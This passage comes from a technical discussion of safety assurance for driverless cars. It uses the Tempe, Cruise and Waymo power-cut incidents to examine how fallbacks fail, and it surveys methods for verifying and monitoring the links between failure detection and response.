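Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

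In many of these cases the car's prediction may have been correct. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo says they can recognise such signals confidently in most situations. The requests were a precaution against a possible error and normally delay a car by only a few seconds, but that day late answers left cars standing in junctions.

The link broke because one event made many cars request help at the same time, which exceeded the remote operators' capacity, as queueing arithmetic predicts. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is a fair description of the cause, but the software still determined when to request help and where to wait. A safety case that covers only the car would miss the problem, since stopping to request help is reasonable for any single car.

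Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the road could mean moving particular cars first. That is hard if remote operators handle every car separately.

A second fallback failed for the same reason. Waymo has a hotline that emergency services can call to have a car moved. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response.

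When other fallbacks failed, firefighters or police officers often had to move the car. Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders moved its cars. The city documented at least four involving driverless cars and believes its records are incomplete. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that both sides now agree the arrangement relies too heavily on first responders.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there do not need to ask about every dark light, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). At a hearing in March, Waymo said it had improved staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. It also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software,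 as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports.

With fewer requests, people also check fewer of the cars' decisions. Waymo therefore needs evidence that its cars cross dark junctions safely without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings provide only part of that evidence, because the company does not say how many a person had approved. Even if all 7,000 were unaided and free of collisions, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 2,300 crossings leads to a collision.

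KQED mentions a similar hazard in Austin, where a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting on 1 March 2026. It does not explain why the car was there or whether the car had sent a request for help, so it is unclear whether a fallback was involved or, if one was, which part of the link failed.

### Three kinds of break

| | Tempe | Cruise | Power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car got wrong | The woman's path | The type of collision | Often nothing, but it was unsure about a dark signal |
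| Intended response | The operator brakes | The car stays where it is | A remote operator confirms, and the car drives on |
| Actual response | Nobody brakes in time | The car pulls over | The car waits in the road |
| Kind of break | No effective response | Wrong response, because the car misidentified the failure | A response that could not cope with many simultaneous requests |
| Second fallback | Volvo's emergency braking, switched off | Stop after wheel slip, which shortened the dragging | Emergency hotline, also overloaded |

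The categories overlap. Misclassification also played a part in Tempe, and the Cruise car had no effective response to the first collision, which happened in front of it. The table lists each incident under the break that did most to turn a manageable situation into a harmful one.

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. When no fallback works, the system needs another without the same weakness, such as automatic braking that works even if the operator is looking at a phone. To guard against a wrong diagnosis, engineers can ask what each fallback would do if the diagnosis were false. Pulling over is harmless if the car has only scraped something but terrible if it has run someone over, whereas staying put for a few seconds is tolerable in both cases. For overload, engineers have to look for events that would make many cars across the fleet request help at once.

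Requiring human confirmation before a vehicle moves might have prevented the dragging in 2023, but it blocked the streets in 2025. Serious collisions are rare and mostly unrelated, so a few operators could answer each request quickly. A power cut can put out the traffic signals at hundreds of junctions, which creates many requests at once. A company could therefore keep human confirmation for collisions and drop it for dark signals, but it would have to reconsider this approach for earthquakes, which could cause many collisions at the same time.

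In all three incidents, protection relied partly on people who responded too late. The operator in Tempe looked up a second before impact, Cruise's remote staff connected after the car had moved off, and Waymo's operators had a backlog of requests. They might have responded in time if the Tempe operator had been alerted earlier, the Cruise car had waited, and Waymo's operators had received fewer requests.

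### How often do fallbacks succeed?

These incidents don't show how often fallbacks fail, because they became known through their failures. Three failures could come from a fallback used six times or from one that worked millions of other times. Successful fallbacks often go unreported, because the car slows down and gets past the sign or pedestrian. Three cases are also too few to show which kind of break is most common, and all three come from American cities and from companies whose cars attracted close attention.

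The records include some successes. About 19 minutes before the crash in Tempe, the car alerted the same operator that it was switching off its self-driving system, and she took control three seconds later. She responded well to that clear request, but before the crash she received none and failed to notice the danger. A single takeover in an ordinary situation can't establish a success rate.

Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In one, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The takeover may have prevented a head-on collision, but it counts as a failure in a list of crashes. Such a list also omits takeovers that prevented a crash altogether.

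Waymo's figures from the power cut are the largest set. More than 96% of the 1,593 long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the company told KQED that its staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. This high rate measures recovery rather than safety, so a car that blocked an ambulance for half an hour and then drove away would count as a success. The figure also leaves out requests that operators answered within two minutes, whose inclusion would raise the success rate, and it includes stops unrelated to a fallback.

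A better estimate would need the number of requests and the length and location of each wait. Waymo treats its detailed stoppage reports to the state as confidential, and SFMTA says San Francisco therefore cannot see how long the stops lasted or whether they were near fire stations and transit lines.

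## How is the link between failure and response checked?

The broken links in Tempe and San Francisco were found only after incidents on the road. A team can find many such breaks earlier by reviewing the written case, which takes the least effort, and then testing the system. After release, the team can monitor how each link performs in service. Every one of these checks can pass while a link is still broken, so a team needs to know what each of them misses.

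### Tracing in both directions

In a forward trace, a reviewer starts from a hazardous failure mode and follows it to its detector, response, end state and evidence. If any of these is missing, the link is broken. For example, a monitor may have no response, or nobody may have tested the response.

In a backward trace, the reviewer starts from each monitor, response and test result and looks for the failure modes it addresses. For the stop-sign car, the trace leads from the stored map to both missed and false signs, so if the supplier changes the map's format, the team has to repeat the tests for both. A backward trace can also reveal an image-quality monitor that is no longer linked to any failure mode. The monitor still rejects correct predictions, so the team should identify a failure mode it addresses or remove it.

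Hawkins and colleagues say that the safety requirements at each level of the design must preserve the intent of those above them, as well as trace back to them. Suppose the car must flag a missed sign at least 39 metres before the line, and an engineer turns this into "compare the camera with the map every half second". At 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers 7 metres between comparisons, so the flag could come only 32 metres before the line, even though the new requirement traces back to the original.

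Software can keep some of these connections up to date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that reruns an analysis whenever an engineer edits the properties to check, then rebuilds the matching part of the GSN diagram so that claims don't point to outdated results. Engineers still have to manually add the labels that connect claims to runtime monitors.

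Tracing shows that the entries exist, but not that they are true. In the Tempe crash, a complete trace could have linked "pedestrian not recognised" to "the operator brakes", even though the operator did not brake before the impact. Tracing also misses any failure mode that is not on the list.

### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason for doubt, and it often begins with "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives this example: the drone's battery has enough charge for the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated.

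Researchers searched 20 years of publications for safety arguments that included defeaters. They found six arguments in 10 papers, including their own work on drones. Two of the researchers classified the defeaters independently, then agreed on seven categories. The table applies these categories to the response to missed stop signs, using invented examples.

| Category | What is in doubt | Example for missed stop signs |
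|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The reasoning | The map check worked on 50 routes, so it works on all routes |
| Context | The conditions of use | A workshop has refitted the camera at the wrong angle |
| Evidence validity | The tests or data | The track tests took place only in dry weather |
| Requirements | The requirement itself | It sets a distance of 39 metres but no maximum speed |
| Structure | The design | The map check and the braking function share a processor |
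| Adversarial | Safety from deliberate interference | Someone jams the satellite signal that locates the car on the map |
| Uncertainty | Knowledge of the system and its surroundings | Nobody knows how long new signs take to reach the map |

The most detailed category, logical fallacies, has 18 types, mostly from an older taxonomy. One is arguing from ignorance, as when a team concludes that a monitor works because nobody has reported a fault.

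Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that every defeater in a finished case should be either refuted or accepted as a remaining risk. The team could refute the doubt about the shared processor by showing that a second processor applies the brakes if the first stops. It might have to accept the delay in map updates as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters can stay in the case so that later reviewers with the same doubts can see how they were answered.

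Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from the claim a team wants to draw from it. For the stop-sign car, a test might show that the map check flagged every detection the testers had deleted, when the team wants to claim that it flags real misses. That claim follows only if a deleted detection resembles a real miss, so this assumption is a good place to look for a defeater.

This search deserves as much effort as testing. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements; the problems were in the requirements themselves. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down, the developers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

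The taxonomy serves as a checklist, but nobody has measured its benefit. Its categories overlap, the sample of six arguments is small, and Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested it with users. They also warn that fixed categories may discourage people from thinking of new doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance, which is a reason to have people who did not build the system search for doubts. Even a good search only identifies doubts, and resolving them often requires a test.

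### Injecting each failure

In fault injection, testers cause a failure on purpose and watch the whole chain from the wrong prediction to the end state. For the stop-sign car, they could change the component's output in these ways:

- Missed sign: delete the detection from every frame.
- Flickering detection: delete it from every other frame.
- Late detection: hold it back until the car is 25 metres from the line.
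- Wrong position: move the reported sign by 10 metres.
- False sign: add a detection on an open road.

Tsai and Hariri injected faults into a simulated car's driving commands and described each fault by its type, activating condition, duration, severity and expected hazard. Duration also matters for a missed stop sign. If the miss lasts until the car has passed the line, it tests the entire response, but a two-frame miss tests almost none of it.

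Their results show why testers should check more than whether the fallback activates. One of the methods they compared, a collision-avoidance monitor, triggered the fallback about 50 times per drive but detected none of the injected mission faults. The car completed 40% of its missions with this monitor, which is no better, given the margin of error, than the 44% it completed without protection. A team that only counted activations could have mistaken this for a working link. With the monitor that predicted the mission's progress, violations of restricted areas fell from 0.31 to 0.15 per drive.

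Where testers inject a failure determines which parts of the system the test covers. If they delete a detection from the component's output, the image and the network's internal values still look normal, so a monitor that examines those has nothing to detect. To test such a monitor, they have to alter the image, for instance by adding glare, or drive towards a low sun. The failure is then harder to control, because the model may recognise the sign anyway. Altered images can also reveal other effects of the real cause, such as glare that also hides the stop line.

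Injection is good at finding breaks between detection and response. For example, feeding the wrong collision type to the Cruise car's software might have shown that the car would pull over with someone underneath. But testers inject only the failures they have thought of, and many of these tests are too dangerous for real roads. Hawkins and colleagues accept simulation for these if the team can justify that the simulation represents the real world. They also suggest connecting real components to the simulation.

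### Is there enough time?

Injection tests also provide the times for a simple calculation. Suppose a parked lorry hides the stop sign until the car is 40 metres from the line. The car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres per second, and brakes firmly at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 13.9² / (2 × 6), or about 16 metres, to stop. That leaves 24 metres, which the car covers in about 1.7 seconds. Detection, decision and switching must all fit into this time. In general:

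time available = d / v − v / (2a)

Here d is the distance to the line, v the speed and a the braking deceleration. The result is sensitive to speed and braking:

| Speed | Deceleration | Braking distance | Time available from 40 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 6 m/s² (firm) | 16 m | 1.7 s |
| 50 km/h | 5 m/s² (wet road) | 19 m | 1.5 s |
| 50 km/h | 3 m/s² (gentle) | 32 m | 0.6 s |
| 60 km/h | 6 m/s² | 23 m | 1.0 s |
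| 45 km/h | 6 m/s² | 13 m | 2.2 s |

Suppose that in the tests the monitor typically takes 0.6 seconds to raise a flag, the software 0.2 seconds to choose a response, and the brakes 0.5 seconds to act. The total of 1.3 seconds leaves 0.4 seconds to spare. If the slowest times are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7 seconds, the total is 1.9 seconds, and the car stops about 2.5 metres beyond the line. A report that gave only average times would not show this overrun. The team could speed up the monitor, or have the car approach such junctions at 45 kilometres an hour, a speed that leaves enough time even in the slowest case.

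This calculation identifies links that are sound but too slow. It assumes that the monitor raises a flag, which depends largely on the monitor's threshold.

### Testing thresholds on unfamiliar threats

Many monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Such a monitor tends to look good when testers set the threshold using the same kind of failure they test the monitor on. To learn how well it detects unexpected kinds of failure, they have to test it on a kind they didn't use to set the threshold.

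Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, did this with 24 monitors for image classifiers, built from four monitoring methods, two types of network and three datasets. Each monitor faced nine threats: three sets of unfamiliar objects, three alterations (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three attacks designed to fool the network. For every threat, the researchers set the threshold in four ways, using:

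- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat itself
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats.

The monitor's threshold was chosen to best balance catching errors against accepting correct predictions. One measure of this balance was the geometric mean of the two rates. A monitor that catches 90% of errors and accepts 80% of correct predictions scores √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85, and one that rejects everything scores zero. With F1, a more common measure, the chosen threshold rejected every test image in 116 of 864 early experiments.

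Thresholds worked best when the team set them using examples of the coming threat and no others. Published results that rely on such examples are therefore likely to be too optimistic about unforeseen failures. Ordinary images alone worked at least as well as ordinary images plus examples of eight unrelated threats, when each approach used the measure better suited to it. Dang and colleagues suggest that varied threats spread the scores so widely that the resulting threshold fits no single threat well.

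The experiments used still images from standard research datasets, so the exact results may not carry over to video from a car. They do support setting the threshold differently depending on whether the hazard analysis lists the triggering condition. If it lists low sun, for example, the team should collect images with low sun to set the threshold. For errors the analysis doesn't list, the team should set the threshold on ordinary driving and report the detection rate on threats it didn't use to set it.

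More recent monitors also rely on data from normal operation. *TMT* (2026) describes a monitor for hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a robot's control model. To set the threshold for one of its two alarms, the developers record the highest score in each normal run, take the value that 99% of runs stay below, and add a margin. *TERMon* (2026) learns normal ranges for eight values from clean data and keeps false alarms within a fixed limit. It then combines the flags from successive predictions to detect lasting problems.

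As with conformal prediction, a limit on false alarms does not guarantee a detection rate, so the team still needs tests with real failures. Combining flags also takes time. Waiting for ten frames at 20 frames per second would use half a second of the 1.7 seconds available to the stop-sign car.

### Verifying the switching logic

After a flag, software has to select the right mode. There are usually only a few modes, so engineers can use a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a model of the logic. Suppose the stop-sign car slows down when it detects a sign and speeds up again when the sign disappears. A branch could hide the sign, causing the car to speed up before the sign reappears too late. A model checker would find this sequence even if a track test never produced the same timing.

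Abeywickrama and colleagues verified the logic of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot patrols at full speed, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a higher one. While slowed or halted, the robot ignores its operator's commands. One model checker explored all 209 states and showed that the logic can never get stuck and always responds the same way to the same events. A second tool calculated probabilities, such as the chance of entering a forbidden zone.

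A proof covers every run of the model, but only for the property as written. One of the robot's properties is meant to ensure that warning-level radiation always triggers the cautious mode. The formula requires only that, at some point in the mission, radiation is at warning level while the robot is in that mode. A robot that ignored the first warning and reacted to the second would pass. (A separate check of the speed command after each radiation reading covers much of this gap.) Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask teams to justify that each formal property captures the intent of the safety requirement, and to combine proofs with tests.

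Verifying the switching also leaves the response unexamined. The proof can show that the robot halts at critical radiation, but not that a highly radioactive spot is a good place to leave it. If the sensor underreports the radiation, the verified logic keeps the robot on patrol. Jäger and colleagues note that in Simplex designs, which switch to a verified backup controller, the guarantees of precomputed switching rules depend on the accuracy of the mathematical certificates behind them.

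Some of the values in these models come from other checks. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), testing supplies known failure modes and calibrated thresholds, while verification supplies monitors and safety constraints. If a test leads the team to change a threshold that the proof relies on, the team has to rerun the proof.

### Looking for common causes

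A single event can break several links at once, even if each link passes its own tests. To find such events, the team lists what each monitor and response depends on, such as power, a processor, the satellite signal, the map, a clean lens or the training data. If an item appears more than once, its failure may be such an event. Hawkins and colleagues call for this analysis throughout development, at every level of the design.

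In the stop-sign car, the map check works only if the car knows where it is, so losing the satellite signal could disable the responses to both missed and false signs. Low sun can affect both the camera component and the second model that checks the sign's outline, because they use the same image. Testers can inject events like these that affect more than one part of the system. They might block the satellite signal, cover a stop sign and see whether the lower speed at every junction is enough to prevent harm.

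Identical copies of a component don't protect against a fault they all share. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience with digital control in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is software faults present in every copy and the established defence is to use diverse designs. Bansal and colleagues think correlated faults are common in learned components too, and recommend using different algorithms or types of sensor.

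The cars in a fleet are identical too, so the team also has to simulate all of them and their remote operators together in an event such as the San Francisco power cut.

The analysis finds shared dependencies that someone has listed. It does not give the probability that two diverse parts fail together.

### Indicators in service

After release, a team can attach a safety performance indicator to a claim. UL 4600 introduced this term, which means a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is no longer true as stated. Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that the standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading ones, such as low-confidence classifications. Leading indicators can give a warning before anyone is harmed.

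For the stop-sign car, the indicators might be:

| Claim | Indicator | Sign of a broken link |
|---|---|---|
| The map check flags a missed sign at least 39 metres before the line | Distance to the line at each flag | Flags at shorter distances |
| After a flag, the car stops at the line | Stopping position after each flag | Stops beyond the line |
| The map and the component rarely miss the same sign | Signs that people find in recordings but neither source reported | More joint misses than the case assumes |
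| Needless stops are rare | Stops where the recording shows no sign | A rate above the target |

The car can measure the first two indicators itself. If the map and the component both miss a sign, the car cannot detect the error, so people have to review a sample of recordings. Naveed and colleagues report that when nobody can supply correct answers, teams use changes in the inputs or predictions as a stand-in. Such a change is a reason to investigate but does not show that a claim is false.

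The rate at which cars use a fallback is easy to record but hard to interpret. A rise may mean more misses, more false alarms or more driving in low sun, so the team also needs the false-alarm rate. A fall may mean that the monitor has stopped working. For example, if the team expects five flags a week across the fleet and they occur independently, the probability of a week with none is less than 1%.

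Indicators can themselves be wrong or incomplete. Herd and Heinemann cite work by Ratiu and others that adds "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators.

### Dynamic assurance cases

A dynamic assurance case changes as evidence arrives from operation. Herd and Heinemann trace the idea to a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli, and propose a way to update confidence in a single claim. Their example is a system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7%.

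The indicator looks at ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. With r good frames and s violations, the method calculates three numbers that add up to 1:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Seven good frames and three violations give a belief of 0.58, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The method then combines these values with the existing confidence in the claim and adds an immediate penalty for the violations. Simply adding the ten frames to the test data as seven successes and three failures would lower the detection rate only from 95.7% to 95.6%.

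In a driving simulator, the detector missed several cones, probably because they hid one another. Confidence in the claim fell at once and recovered slowly, which makes the method useful as an alarm. Because of the penalty, however, the confidence value is no longer an estimate of how often the detector fails, so a team should not use it in a risk calculation.

The simulator also provided the position of every cone, information that a car on the road does not have. Herd and Heinemann treat successive groups of frames as independent, although a blocked view can last for many frames. They suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, to avoid unstable reactions. In a safety case, that waiting period has to be short enough for the hazard. A dynamic case also cannot update a claim that has no indicator, so that claim keeps its original confidence whatever happens on the road.

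### Updating failure rates by situation

CUBICS, the method that exposed the detector's poor results in fog, does aim to estimate how often a component fails. Herd and colleagues divide the operational design domain into situations. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight. The method keeps a separate count of successes and failures for each and updates it in two steps:

1. Estimate the probability of each situation at the moment of the observation.
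2. Divide the observation among the situations in proportion. If the car is 80% sure that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather.

Each estimate starts from a neutral assumption, which matters less as data accumulate. The estimated detection probability is (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), where r is the number of detections and s the number of misses. The detector missed the only truck in the road images that appeared in fog at night, so the estimate for that situation is one-third instead of zero, with an uncertainty of 0.67. Nearly all of this estimate comes from the starting assumption, so more data are needed, and the result is no basis for driving in fog.

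Herd and colleagues first tested the method on 5,000 simulated observations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates in all eight situations and remained less certain in the rare ones. But the situation was always known in the simulation, so this test did not cover step 2.

Misidentifying the situation can seriously distort the estimates. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into other situations and found that even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk, which rests on only 22 observations. By their formula, if just 1% of the clear-day evidence, about 42 observations, is wrongly assigned to that situation, the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.51 and its uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. The errors create false confidence in this example, although Herd and colleagues conclude that such errors mainly blur the differences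 between situations without creating false confidence.

The number of situations also grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, many with hardly any data. All misses count equally, whether the pedestrian is near or far. CUBICS covers only situations that someone has defined.

It also gives old data the same weight as new data. Suppose a component has missed 100 of 10,000 signs and then, after towns change their signs, misses 50 of the next 1,000. The combined estimate of its miss rate is 1.4%, although it now misses 5% of signs.

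CUBICS can detect when a failure mode has become more common in a known situation than the assurance case assumes, but it does not check whether the fallback works. To check that, the team would have to count flagged and successfully handled misses in the same way.

### After a model update

Old evidence is a particular problem when developers retrain the model. In the framework of Abeywickrama and colleagues, the team follows the traces from whatever has changed to the claims that depend on it, and classifies each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. It then plans new proofs, simulations or reviews according to their cost and the importance of the claim for safety. For a retrained stop-sign model, the result might be:

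- Valid: after a flag, the car stops at the line. The braking software is the same.
- Invalid: the map and the component rarely miss the same sign. The new model misses different signs.
- Uncertain: the map check raises its flag at least 39 metres before the line. The testers deleted detections for this test, so it does not depend on which signs the model misses, but the new model may take longer to process an image.

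Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far implemented only the part before release, and their robot has no learned component, so the classification has not been tested for a retrained network. Even a perfect classification would cover only the claims already in the case. If the new model fails in a way the old one never did, the case has no claim to reopen, so the team also has to repeat the hazard analysis and the injection tests.
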